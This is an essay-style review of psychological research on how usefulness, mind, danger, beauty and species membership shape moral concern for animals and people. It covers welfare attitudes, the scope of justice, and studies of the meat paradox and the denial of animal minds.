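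A simple account of exclusion does not easily explain that condition, because if someone thinks justice has nothing to do with immigrants, it should not matter whether he believes that people get what they deserve. Lima-Nunes and colleagues explain the result by people's wish to keep seeing themselves as fair. Someone who believes in a just world needs an excuse before he can support treating immigrants worse, and saying that justice doesn't apply to them provides one. On this account, people do exclude immigrants from justice, but the exclusion comes after the hostility and helps people act on it.

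The first study can't show which came first, since a person who supports a harsh policy may decide afterwards that justice doesn't apply to the people it hurts. The experiments are better evidence, but participants who came to see their group's scope of justice as narrow may have taken this as a sign of what other citizens think and gone along with them.

The research did not consider whether immigrants are useful. The social security example is suggestive, because people often complain that immigrants take more out of such schemes than they pay in. But a researcher would have to vary participants' beliefs about immigrants' contributions to find out whether those beliefs change the scope of justice or only what participants think a fair payment would be.

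An interview-style case shows how the language of desert can mislead. According to a review by Lima-Nunes and colleagues, Chris Coryn and Catherine Borshuk (2006) asked Americans whether to include a Muslim American family in their scope of justice. Those who excluded the family cited international conflicts and the terrorist attacks on the United States as justification, often in the language of revenge. They sounded as if they were judging what the family deserved, but the family had not attacked anyone, so on any ordinary view of desert they should not have excluded it.

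### Welfare recipients

Welfare is the best of these cases for studying usefulness, because people argue constantly about whether recipients contribute. *Who Deserves Help?* (Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues, 2012) reported an analysis of survey data from 49 countries. In all but one, people who blamed laziness for poverty were significantly more opposed to government efforts to reduce it. The pattern holds across very different cultures and welfare systems, so American individualism can't be the whole explanation.

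Petersen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 207 Danish political science students imagined a man on social welfare. One group learned nothing more about him. A second read that he had always had a regular job until an injury at work and was keen to go back. A third read that he was fit and healthy, had never had a regular job and was not motivated to get one. The students then said whether the man should face stricter requirements to take part in programmes such as job training, and whether they often felt anger or compassion towards people like him. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the published regressions.

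| The man in the description | Support for stricter requirements | Anger | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further details | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Injured and keen to work | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Healthy and unwilling to work | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

A few words about effort substantially changed the students' support for strictness. It rose by 0.20 when the man was described as lazy and fell by 0.22 when he was described as injured. Emotions accounted for most of the effect of laziness. The lazy man aroused 0.26 more anger than the man described without details, and each point of anger went with 0.34 more support for strictness, so anger accounts for 0.26 × 0.34, or about 0.09, of the increase. Lower compassion accounts for another 0.03. The remaining direct effect, about 0.09, was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. For the injured man, emotions explained less, about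 0.06 of the reduction.

By the standard set out earlier, these students had kept the welfare recipient within their scope of justice, because facts about what he deserved strongly affected how they wanted to treat him. This was true across the political spectrum. When the students knew nothing else about the man, the least egalitarian supported strictness 0.58 points more than the most egalitarian. Once they learned whether he was trying to find work, the political difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. People who seem to have dismissed welfare recipients as a group can evidently still judge one of them on his merits. The experiment didn't compare him with someone the students fully accepted, such as an employed neighbour, so it can't show whether they gave less weight to treating him fairly.

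In two surveys, Petersen and colleagues separated willingness to contribute from ability. They asked 1,537 Danes and 274 American students whether most welfare recipients were making an effort or were lazy, and whether they were intelligent or unintelligent. People who saw more effort felt less anger (correlations of −0.47 in Denmark and −0.44 in the United States) and more compassion (0.36 and 0.43). Perceived intelligence correlated more weakly with these emotions, and its correlations nearly vanished after controlling for perceived effort. The only one still statistically significant was 0.05, with compassion in Denmark.

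An unintelligent person who tries hard may contribute less than a clever one who doesn't, yet people's anger depended on how hard recipients tried. People seemed to care more about whether recipients were willing to be useful than about how useful they could be. Petersen (2014), in *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping*, describes a rule of thumb in which people ask whether recipients are trying to get by on their own.

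Petersen and colleagues explain the rule by the conditions in which humans evolved. Hunters often come home with nothing through bad luck, so a poor catch is weak evidence of whether a man will share when his luck improves. Some people are worse at hunting but may return their neighbours' help in other ways. A group that refused food to everyone who had failed to catch anything would lose many good partners. It makes more sense to get angry with those who could help and won't, because anger may lead them to change.

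The evolutionary explanation is harder to establish than the survey results, but the surveys also have weaknesses. Intelligence is a poor measure of productivity. "Lazy" is already an accusation, so it is unsurprising that people who choose the word also report anger. Laziness also can't explain how people treat insects, because a beetle can't be lazy. If people think someone deserves less mainly because he refuses to contribute, they must have another reason for doing less for a useless insect, unless they think of insects as they do people.

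People who are angry with someone seem to still expect something of that person. Petersen and colleagues describe contempt, by contrast, as an emotion that leads people to avoid someone. Once they had allowed for the other emotions, seeing recipients as lazy did little by itself to increase contempt. But in both countries, people who saw recipients as lazy felt much more contempt the more incompetent they thought the recipients were. Someone seen as both lazy and incompetent may therefore be closer to real exclusion than someone seen as only lazy. However, the surveys don't show that people who felt contempt thought fairness no longer applied.

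Sznycer, Lopez Seal and colleagues (2017), several of whom had worked with Petersen on the welfare studies, concluded in *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest* that these three motives shape support for redistribution and that a taste for fairness does not. If they are right, learning that a man is trying to find work may raise compassion for him without any judgment about what is fair. So facts about desert can sometimes affect treatment even when fairness is not the reason. The test outlined above is therefore more informative when such facts make no difference, because that makes exclusion a more likely explanation. If they do make a difference, researchers still need to ask people why.

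### How Opotow could reply

Opotow could reply by pointing to her 1990 definition, which counts people as morally excluded when others see them as undeserving, expendable or nobody at all. Judging that useless beings deserve less would then be one form of moral exclusion, and Olson and colleagues would have described that form in more detail without refuting her account. This reply is reasonable, but it undermines another part of her account, which treats the belief that fairness applies to a being as a sign of inclusion. If someone can hold that belief and still exclude the being, the belief no longer shows who is included.

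A better argument for her would be that people often judge what someone deserves after they have already excluded them. Slaveholders called the people they enslaved lazy, but they had not chosen whom to enslave by assessing how hard each person worked. A psychologist who interviewed them might have heard them talk at length about what people deserved and concluded that they were applying principles of justice. We can test whether people are applying such principles by seeing whether relevant facts change their minds. Such facts changed the Danish students' minds, but the Muslim family's innocence apparently did not sway the Americans who excluded them.

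Opotow could also argue that most of the experiments that count against her view took place in mild conditions. Giving to charity involves no serious conflict, and participants in a study usually have time to think about what is fair. People may exclude a target from fairness only in a bitter conflict, or when the target is so remote that they never consider what it deserves. But Opotow's own participants were students reading about a beetle, with nothing of their own at stake. If exclusion requires severe conflict, her experiments may not have produced it either.

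The view that useless beings lose fairness is easier to defend when those beings are remote from us. Hafer and colleagues found that justice matters most for beings at a moderate distance and less for very remote ones. Most people would probably place a colleague or an unemployed neighbour at a moderate distance, and a beetle about as far away as an animal can be. So the two sides may each be right about different beings. A person whom others regard as useless mostly faces a judgment about whether he deserves help, and it can go in his favour if he seems to be trying. A useless insect may never be judged at all, so learning that it pollinates crops might give people their first reason to consider what it deserves.

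A version of the marmot experiment that uses beetles could test that suggestion. If usefulness brings an insect within the scope of justice, people should care more when the insect is useful about whether the county destroyed its habitat by mistake. If usefulness only raises what the insect deserves, the county's fault should matter equally in both cases.

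## How much does usefulness matter beside mind, danger and beauty?

Animals that people find useful often have other traits that could raise their moral standing. A guard dog is also clever, affectionate and pleasant to look at, so it is hard to say how much of its standing comes from guarding. Researchers have closely studied other influences, chiefly a being's mind, the danger it poses, its beauty and whether it is human. They have seldom measured usefulness in the same studies, so most comparisons have to be indirect.

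### Mind

Mind perception has two parts, experience and agency, which may matter for different harms. Torture is bad for a being that can feel pain, while painless killing takes away a future, which should matter more to a being that can make plans. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, tested this idea in three studies with about 470 participants.

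In the first, 149 people from the United States and Canada read about two sadists. One shoots random victims dead, instantly and painlessly, and the other tortures victims briefly and lets them go. Some participants read that the victims were animals and the others that they were people. They rated which sadist's actions were worse on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), where 4 meant indifference. The average was 3.00 for animals and 4.53 for people.

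The answer for animals bears on usefulness, although Myers and colleagues did not design the study to test it. Shooting a cat that catches mice ends its usefulness, while a cat that survives torture will probably go on catching them. People who valued animals mainly for their services should therefore object more to the killing. These participants objected more to the torture, which suggests that they cared about what the animals felt. But the text didn't specify the kind of animal, so some participants may have pictured one that provides no services, such as a squirrel.

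The second study asked 161 students at the University of Warwick about 22 victims, half of them human. This time, the participants thought torture was worse than killing for people as well as for animals, though by a smaller margin for people. Each extra point of agency a student saw in a victim, on a five-point scale, moved their answer 0.21 points towards killing being worse, and each extra point of experience moved it 0.12 points towards torture being worse. If the victim was human, the answer moved another 0.32 points towards killing being worse, after allowing for agency and experience.

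In the third study, another 163 students compared seven victims in pairs. One group judged torture and the other judged killing. The table gives the average condemnation of harm to each victim. A positive number means students thought harm to that victim was worse than harm to the other six.

| Victim | Perceived experience (1 to 5) | Torture | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
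| Orangutan | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Cow | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Octopus | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Pigeon | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Condemnation closely tracked perceived experience. Each extra point of experience went with 0.46 more points of condemnation, while agency made no detectable difference. Agency may still matter, because students who saw more of one tended to see more of the other (a correlation of 0.82), which makes their effects hard to separate. Knowing whether the victim was human improved the prediction of condemnation for killing but not for torture.

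Usefulness does not predict this order very well. Cows supply milk, meat and leather, and octopuses are of very little use to most English students, yet the two came out about equal. The cow is an awkward example, though, because much of what people want from it requires killing it.

### Being human

People usually put humans before animals, and an obvious explanation is that humans have more advanced minds. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this priority would remain if humans and animals had equally advanced minds.

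Caviola and colleagues first asked 250 Americans who should get a life-saving medicine when there was enough for only one patient. The patients were chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans, each with either a higher or a lower level of mental capacity. The researchers told participants that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all the patients could suffer equally. They excluded 41 people who still rated the chimpanzees' minds as inferior. Among the rest, 78 per cent favoured the human when both patients had the higher level. When the human had the lower level and the chimpanzee the higher, 66 per cent still favoured the human and only 14 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

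A second study, with 253 Americans, extended the range to chimpanzees whose minds scientists had enhanced to the human level or beyond.

| Who had the greater mental capacity | Favoured the human | Equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

On a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4, participants favoured the human by an average of 1.99 points when the human had the better mind and by 1.50 points when the minds were equal. About three-quarters of the preference therefore remained, and the same calculation for the first study gives about 85 per cent. These percentages are rough, because the rating scale has no natural units, but they suggest that mental capacity explains the smaller part of the priority people give to humans.

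Some philosophers argue that a being's moral status depends on the mind typical of its species, and that this is why a severely disabled human outranks a clever chimpanzee. Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way by inventing extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some of the 559 participants read that Atlans typically have minds like ours, and others that they typically have basic ones. Both versions included a few exceptions. Participants favoured humans over Atlans 55 per cent of the time in the first version and 60 per cent in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third group compared humans with monkeys and favoured the humans 85 per cent of the time.

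Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership itself, or speciesism, is the main reason people put humans first. The results for monkeys complicate this a little. If only membership in our species mattered, monkeys and Atlans should have done about equally well, since neither are human.

Usefulness seems unlikely to explain why people favoured humans in these studies. In the first study, the humans with lower capacity could not plan ahead or form advanced thoughts, so they would presumably contribute little. A chimpanzee with a superhuman mind might contribute a great deal, but most participants in the second study still preferred to save a less capable human. They may have thought of the grief of the human's family, which is a harm to other people but is separate from the human's usefulness. Caviola and colleagues did not vary what either patient could do for others, so the studies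 can't exclude a small effect of usefulness.

### Danger

In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argued that psychologists had focused on animals' minds and overlooked whether people think an animal is harmful. They used "harmfulness" to mean a disposition to hurt others, with benevolence at the opposite end.

*Cruel Nature*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, describes the four studies, all online surveys of Americans. In the first, participants judged photographs of real animals, wild and domesticated. In the second, they read about an alien species, whose traits the researchers could choose because participants had no prior opinion of it. In both studies, participants gave harmful animals lower moral standing, regardless of how intelligent or able to feel the animals seemed.

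The third study described a stray dog in the participant's neighbourhood. The dog's harmful disposition lowered its standing, rather than its capacity to act on it. So a vicious dog with no teeth should lose more standing than a gentle dog with a powerful bite. In the fourth study, Piazza and colleagues varied how the dog behaved towards people and towards other dogs. They concluded that the effect mainly reflects concern for human welfare.

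Later work suggests that danger and mind may be harder to separate than these results imply. In six studies, *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* found that harmful conduct lowered moral standing, and that a fall in perceived agency mediated the loss. This need not contradict Piazza and colleagues' results. A harmful animal could lose standing when its mind is held constant, and lose more when people are also free to think less of its mind.

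### Why usefulness and safety are easy to confuse

Opotow put benefit and harm at opposite ends of one scale, so on her account an animal that hurts people ranks below one that is merely useless. If danger lowers an animal's moral standing mainly because people fear it will hurt other people, much of what Piazza and colleagues call harmfulness would count as low usefulness on her scale.

A beetle that eats stored grain has no wish to hurt anyone, while a vicious dog may do its neighbours no harm if it never gets loose. Many animals are both useful and dangerous. Honeybees sting, and a guard dog is useful partly because it might bite. Other animals, such as a newt in a pond, are neither useful nor dangerous.

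A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of usefulness and danger. Suppose participants read about an unfamiliar island lizard. Half read that it eats mosquitoes that spread malaria, and half read that it eats gnats that bother nobody. Within each half, some read that its bite can put a person in hospital, and the others read that its bite can't break the skin. Everyone then rates the lizard's moral standing from 1 to 7. The ratings in the table are invented.

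| | Harmless bite | Dangerous bite |
|---|---|---|
| Eats malaria mosquitoes | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Eats gnats | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Here usefulness adds 0.5 points whether or not the lizard is dangerous, and danger subtracts 1.5 points whether or not it is useful. A researcher who compared only a safe, useful lizard with a dangerous, useless one would find a 2-point difference and might attribute all of it to usefulness, although three-quarters of it comes from danger.

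The same 2-point difference could arise in another way. Perhaps people don't rate a useful animal lower for being dangerous, and the lizard that eats malaria mosquitoes gets 5.0 whether it is dangerous or harmless, while the other ratings stay the same. Usefulness would then add 2 points for a dangerous animal but only half a point for a harmless one. Only an experiment with all four versions can tell these possibilities apart. With 400 participants, each version would have 100 readers, but the overall effect of usefulness would still be measured by comparing 200 readers with 200 others.

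The bites would have to be rare, or the lizard might do more harm than its mosquito-eating does good and no longer be useful overall. Researchers could also add a version in which the lizard attacks only other lizards. It would still have a harmful disposition, but people would benefit from it as much as before. If its moral standing still fell, people would be reacting to its disposition rather than to any harm to themselves.

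### Beauty

Beauty can also affect moral standing, and the research on it is unusual because it measured usefulness too. In *Beyond Aesthetic Judgment*, Klebl, Luo and Bastian (2021) ran six studies with 1,662 people in all to test whether beauty matters even for things that can't feel, such as buildings.

In the first study, participants saw a beautiful and an ugly version of a fish, a butterfly and a bird, and said how much they wanted to protect each one. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they also rated how much each animal made them think of something pure, how useful and inspiring it seemed, and how disgusted, afraid or sad it made them. Participants wanted to protect the beautiful animals more than the ugly ones, and perceived purity and usefulness both mediated the effect.

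The pattern was similar for other subjects, as Ellwood (2021) reports in *People perceive humans, animals, and landscapes that are beautiful as having a higher moral standing*:

| What participants saw | What carried the effect of beauty on the wish to protect |
|---|---|
| Animals | Purity, usefulness |
| Human faces | Purity, usefulness, less apparent sadness |
| Landscapes | Purity, usefulness, inspiration, seeming alive |
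| Buildings | Purity, usefulness, inspiration, apparent age |

It is odd that usefulness is on this list, because a photograph of a butterfly doesn't show what the butterfly does for anyone. Participants probably liked the beautiful butterfly and assumed that it had other good qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. In that case, perceived usefulness is partly a result of liking the animal. A survey might then find that people care most about the animals they consider useful, even if usefulness has no influence of its own, because people both care more about attractive animals and rate them as more useful.

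Klebl and colleagues varied the birds' beauty but only measured how useful people thought the birds were, so they can't show that believing a bird useful made anyone want to protect it. Opotow's 1993 experiment avoids this problem because she told students what the beetle did instead of leaving them to guess from its looks.

In their last two studies, Klebl and colleagues used a scale that asked whether a thing matters morally for its own sake, instead of measuring the wish to protect it. Beautiful animals and buildings again scored higher. Ellwood names purity as the link across all six studies, but mentions usefulness only for the four that measured the wish to protect. If usefulness played a role only in those four, that would fit Opotow's 1994 finding that usefulness directly affects protection.

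Nobody thinks that a beautiful town hall or the Grand Canyon can suffer, and some participants may have meant only that it would be a pity to lose the building. Even so, beauty seems to increase people's concern for things in which they see no mind, and usefulness could conceivably do the same.

### Several properties at once

Studies of one property at a time can't show which property matters most, because one researcher may describe a very dangerous dog and another a slightly useful beetle. Having the same people judge the same animals on many properties allows a better comparison.

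*How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021) describes a study of this kind with 241 English schoolchildren and 152 adults, most of them British. Participants rated animals on seven properties. Then they imagined that 18 animals and a human all had a fatal disease, and ranked them in the order they would give them medicine. The table shows how closely the animals' ranking on each property matched that order across the 18 animals. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

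| Property | Ages 6 to 8 | Ages 8 to 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to humans | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Intelligence | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Capacity for pain | −0.03 | −0.34 | 0.69 |
| Attractiveness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Special abilities, such as flight | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| How good it would taste | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Harmfulness | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

Adults gave priority to animals that seemed like humans, mostly meaning those that seemed intelligent and able to feel pain. Young children relied more on looks. The children also thought smaller animals feel more pain when someone hits or steps on them, which may be why they did not rank animals higher for seeming able to feel pain.

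The result for harmfulness seems to directly contradict Piazza and colleagues. Part of the explanation is that adults thought dangerous animals were more intelligent (a correlation of 0.52), so intelligence may raise a wolf's ranking as much as danger lowers it. If we use the published correlations to compare animals that seem equally intelligent, the correlation for harmfulness changes from 0.13 to about −0.40. Piazza and colleagues would predict a change in that direction, but with only 18 animals it could easily be chance. A model that included intelligence, pain, attractiveness and taste explained 80 per cent of the variation in adults' rankings with or without harmfulness.

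Participants rated how good an animal would taste, but no other kind of usefulness, such as pollination, pest control or guarding sheep. One hint that these other uses matter is that most age groups ranked bees around the middle, while other invertebrates were mostly near the bottom. Bees pollinate crops and make honey, which may explain why people rank them fairly high even though they sting. But people may also think bees are clever, or have heard that they are under threat.

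The best model for adults explained 87 per cent of the variation, but general usefulness could still account for more than the other 13 per cent. Usefulness may overlap with the properties in the model, as it did with beauty in the work of Klebl and colleagues. The model would also probably fit another 18 animals less well, because the researchers chose it for its fit to these 18.

A larger study has the same gap. Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Images Database*, had 509 Portuguese participants each rate 12 animals from a set of 120 photographs. The ratings that best predicted moral attitudes were cuteness, edibility, capacity to feel and familiarity. Participants also rated dangerousness, but it was not a main predictor. The result for edibility is partly circular, because one of the two moral attitudes measured was whether it is acceptable to kill the animal for human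 consumption.

No one can yet quantify how much usefulness matters compared with properties such as mind, danger and beauty. Mind and likeness to humans are the strongest predictors of moral concern among adults, and usefulness probably doesn't matter more than they do for animals people know well. It could matter more for insects, in which people see little mind and often little beauty. The measured effect of danger seems to depend heavily on the method. It is clear when researchers describe an animal's disposition, but weak when participants rank familiar animals.

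### The animal and the person judging it

All these comparisons are about how an animal's traits affect people's concern for it, but people also differ from one another. In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics in shaping the moral circle*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) measured how much of the variation in moral concern comes from each source, using two studies with 836 people from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

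Their method splits the variation into three parts. In an invented example, Maya and Luis each rate their concern for a dolphin and a bee from 0 to 10.

| | Dolphin | Bee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Luis | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The ratings differ between beings, with the dolphin averaging 2 points more than the bee, and between judges, with Maya averaging 2 points more than Luis. If these were the only differences, Maya would give the dolphin 7 and the bee 5, and Luis would give them 5 and 3. Each rating is actually 1 point away from that, because Maya cares much more about dolphins than about bees and Luis doesn't. This 1-point gap is the interaction between judge and being. In this example, the difference between beings, the difference between judges and the interaction each account for a third of the variation.

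Jaeger and Wilks found that the being judged, the person judging, and the interaction between the two all mattered substantially, and that the interaction explained as much of the variation in judgments as either of the others. Knowing that the animal is a dolphin helps predict a judgment as much as knowing that Maya is the judge, but you couldn't tell from either fact that she is particularly fond of dolphins. Some of the interaction in any such study may be careless answering, which can't be distinguished from personal preference unless people rate everything twice.

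This matters more for usefulness than for most of the other properties. People broadly agree that a dolphin is cleverer than a bee, but an animal's usefulness varies from person to person. A beekeeper earns her living from her bees, while her neighbour, who is severely allergic to stings, would be safer without them. If usefulness affects moral standing, it may raise the bee's standing for the beekeeper but not for her neighbour. A study that averages their ratings before comparing the bee with other animals would miss most of that effect.

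## When does being useful cost an animal its protection?

Perceived usefulness covers bees, pigs and laboratory mice, since people expect to gain from all three. But the gain can depend on keeping the animal alive or on harming it. Bees must be alive to pollinate, which gives people who want pollination a reason to protect them. Pigs must be killed for pork, and laboratory mice benefit people by catching diseases, so people who want these benefits have a reason not to protect the animals.

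An animal's usefulness is harmless use if people would still benefit from it when everyone treated the animal well, and harmful use if they would not. Bees are an example of harmless use, since they would still pollinate orchards. Using pigs for bacon is harmful because it requires killing them. Many animals fall in between. A laying hen provides eggs while she is alive, but farmers usually kill her once she lays fewer.

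Opotow's theory doesn't clearly predict how harmful use affects an animal's moral standing. On her account, usefulness widens the scope of justice and conflict narrows it. She could vary the two separately with her beetle, but with a pig they rise together, because the more people want pork, the more their interests conflict with the pig's interest in staying alive. Psychologists who study meat eating have proposed more specifically that people who benefit from harming an animal come to think it has less of a mind.

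### Beef, nuts and the meat paradox

Most people eat animals but dislike harm to them, a conflict known as the meat paradox. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) tested whether people ease this conflict by caring less about animals. Participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts, then reported how far they felt obliged to show moral concern for animals and judged a cow's moral standing and mental states.

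People who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general, and gave the cow lower moral standing, than people who had eaten nuts. Eating beef also led them to see the cow as less capable of suffering, but only indirectly. The effect on animals in general is more surprising, since the snack had harmed only cattle. But the beef may just have reminded people that cows are food, and nuts are a poor comparison for testing this because they don't bring any animal to mind.

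*Don't Mind Meat* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) covered a wider range of animals. In the first of its three studies, 63 Australian students who ate meat rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. They also said whether they would eat each animal, how bad they would feel about eating it and how wrong eating it would be. Students were less willing to eat animals that they thought had more mental capacity (a correlation of −0.42 across the animals). Perceived mental capacity correlated much more strongly with how bad they would feel (0.77) and how wrong eating the animal seemed (0.80).

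A correlation of −0.42 means that perceived mind accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in edibility. Taste and custom could explain much of the rest. Few students want to eat a housefly, for example, even though they see little mind in it. The correlation also doesn't show whether seeing less mind in animals leads people to eat them, or eating animals leads people to see less mind in them.

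### How a benefit could lower an animal's standing

Bastian and colleagues explain the connection by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Their account has four steps:

1. A person benefits from harm to an animal. She is about to eat roast lamb, for example.
2. Something reminds her that the lamb came from an animal that could suffer. This conflicts with her belief that hurting animals is wrong, and she feels uncomfortable.
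3. She could give up the lamb, but she wants it. Instead she lowers her estimate of how much sheep think and feel.
4. Her discomfort eases, because harming a creature with little mind seems less wrong. The sheep has lost moral standing in her eyes.

If this is right, people should lower their estimate of an animal's mind when something reminds them of the harm, and especially when they are committed to eating the meat. To test the effect of a reminder, Bastian and colleagues' second study showed 66 meat-eating students a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field and told them it would spend most of its time grazing. After an unrelated task of about five minutes, the students saw the other animal and read that it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On a 7-point scale of mental capacities, they gave the grazing animal an average of 4.30 and the animal bound for the abattoir 4.08.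 Both pictures showed the animal standing in grass, so nothing visible could explain the difference.

The third study tested commitment. The 120 students who completed it rated a cow or a sheep, did something else for 20 minutes, and agreed to eat whatever the researchers gave them. They all then wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the shop. Half expected to taste roast meat afterwards and half expected an apple, and both foods sat on the table while they wrote. While the experimenter went to find plates, the students rated the animal they had not rated before. For the group expecting meat, this was the animal the roast came from.

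| Expected food | First rating of mind | Second rating of mind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4.40 | 4.38 | −0.02 |
| Roast beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 | −0.28 |

This is the best evidence for the account, because both groups spent the same time thinking about meat production and only the one about to eat meat lowered its ratings. It also shows that thinking about an animal's use does not always make people deny its mind. Bastian and colleagues suggest that members of the apple group could easily write about slaughter without feeling that it concerned their own meal.

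The evidence that denial makes people feel better is weaker. The meat group reported slightly more negative feeling than the apple group (2.03 against 1.84), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among all the students, lowering the rating of the animal's mind by one more point was associated with 0.45 points less negative feeling. The meat group lowered its ratings by 0.26 points more than the apple group did. By this calculation, denial would have reduced the meat group's negative feeling by about 0.12 points (0.26 × 0.45), and without it the gap between the groups would have been about 0.31 points instead of 0.19.

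But nobody assigned students to deny the animal's mind, so those who lowered their ratings may never have been bothered by the prospect of eating roast lamb. The theory can also explain any result on mood too easily. If the meat group had felt worse, that would have counted as a sign of dissonance. Since it did not feel clearly worse, the explanation is that the dissonance had already gone away.

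### A kangaroo that no participant would eat

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, asked whether the discomfort is needed. Perhaps the word "food" makes people think about flavour and tenderness, and they stop thinking about pain. To separate this from guilt, Bratanova and colleagues chose an animal their 80 American participants would never eat, Bennett's tree kangaroo. They told everyone that it lived in Papua New Guinea and was in no danger of extinction. Each participant read one of four versions of the text.

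| Version | Does the kangaroo die? | Do people kill it? | Do people eat it? | Perceived capacity to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | Not mentioned | No | No | Higher |
| Storms knock it out of trees | Yes | No | No | Higher |
| People collect and eat the fallen ones | Yes | No | Yes | Lower |
| People hunt and eat it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lower |

When participants had read that local people ate the kangaroo, they thought it would suffer less if harmed. Neither its death nor hunting made a detectable difference by itself. Since no participant was going to eat the kangaroo, cognitive dissonance is an unlikely explanation.

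In the version where people collect fallen kangaroos, they benefit from the animals without hurting them, yet readers judged these kangaroos no more able to suffer than the hunted ones. This result does not fit easily with a simple contrast between harmful and harmless use. An animal may lose standing when people think of its body as a material, even if nobody harms it to get the material. But with only about 20 readers for each version, a moderate difference between hunting and collecting could have gone undetected.

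The effect on moral concern was less clear. The food versions lowered perceived capacity to suffer by 0.403 standardized units, and each unit of that capacity was associated with 0.511 units more belief that the kangaroo deserved moral treatment. The indirect effect was therefore −0.403 × 0.511, or about −0.206. The direct effect was near zero (+0.019), so the total was about −0.187. If the food label had no effect, a total at least this far from zero would still occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

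Usefulness affected protection directly in Opotow's 1994 study, but in Bratanova and colleagues' study the effect was entirely due to what people thought the animal could feel. The second study compared a kangaroo that people ate with one they didn't use at all. A fifth group, told that the kangaroo spreads the seeds of a valuable fruit tree, would have shown whether only use as food has this effect.

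### Does the effect hold up?

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies by Bastian and colleagues with a much larger sample, analysing answers from 959 people who ate meat. The researchers settled their methods and had them reviewed before collecting data, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the best result. The correlation between ratings of animals' minds and ratings of their edibility was −0.45, almost the same as in the earlier work. Saying that an animal would be slaughtered lowered ratings of its mind by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original.

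The replication succeeded, but it kept a weakness of the original design, in which participants always rated the grazing animal first and the animal for slaughter second. People who answer the same long questionnaire twice may give lower ratings the second time because they are bored, and a larger sample would not remove this effect. The apple group in the third study offers some reassurance because its ratings hardly changed between the first animal and the second. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that study, so the finding that most directly supports dissonance still comes from 120 students.

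Other studies of the link between mind and edibility have had mixed results. The Association for Psychological Science's *From Our Pets to Our Plates* reports the link in American, Canadian, Hong Kong Chinese and Indian samples. But according to Jacobs and colleagues, the Portuguese study of 120 animal photographs found no relationship between an animal's capacity to think or feel and how edible it seemed. The choice of animals may matter, because the photographs showed a wide variety, whereas most of the 32 animals on the Australian list were mammals.

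In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) asked who denies animals' minds. According to dissonance theory, people who love both animals and meat feel the most conflict and should deny the most, while people indifferent to animals have no conflict to resolve. Tan and colleagues ran two studies, with 355 and 251 participants, in which people saw one farm animal at pasture and another that was going to become meat. Some saw the harmed animal first and others saw it second, which controls for order effects.

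People more committed to eating meat denied the harmed animal's mind more strongly, as the theory predicts. So did people who were less able to regulate their emotions and people who scored lower on openness/intellect, a personality trait that includes comfort with uncertainty. But in the first study, neither solidarity with animals nor empathy for them detectably affected how far people lowered their ratings of the animal's mind. That counts against the theory, because people who aren't concerned about animals should feel no dissonance. As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, all the evidence for dissonance is indirect.

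A better test would include people who don't eat meat and so have no reason to feel guilty about it. In 2022 Urban, Beran and colleagues registered a plan, *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, to check whether the effect is stronger among people who eat meat. If vegetarians lower their ratings just as much, they must have a reason other than justifying their own diet.

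### Do people eat what they already think is mindless?

Perhaps people form beliefs about animals' minds first and choose their diets accordingly. Someone who believes that prawns feel nothing, for example, can eat them with a clear conscience without deceiving herself. Forming beliefs first would produce the same correlation between how much of a mind people think an animal has and how edible they consider it, and would also explain why vegetarians and meat eaters see animals differently.

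Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this explanation in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*. They found that vegetarians and vegans attributed greater mental capacities to most categories of animal, not only those farmed for food. If meat eaters denied minds purely to excuse their meals, they should underrate pigs and cows but have no motive to underrate songbirds. A gap across most animals looks more like a lasting difference in how people see animals. But eating meat could still cause this gap if denial spreads from one animal to others, as people's lower concern for all animals after eating dried beef suggests.

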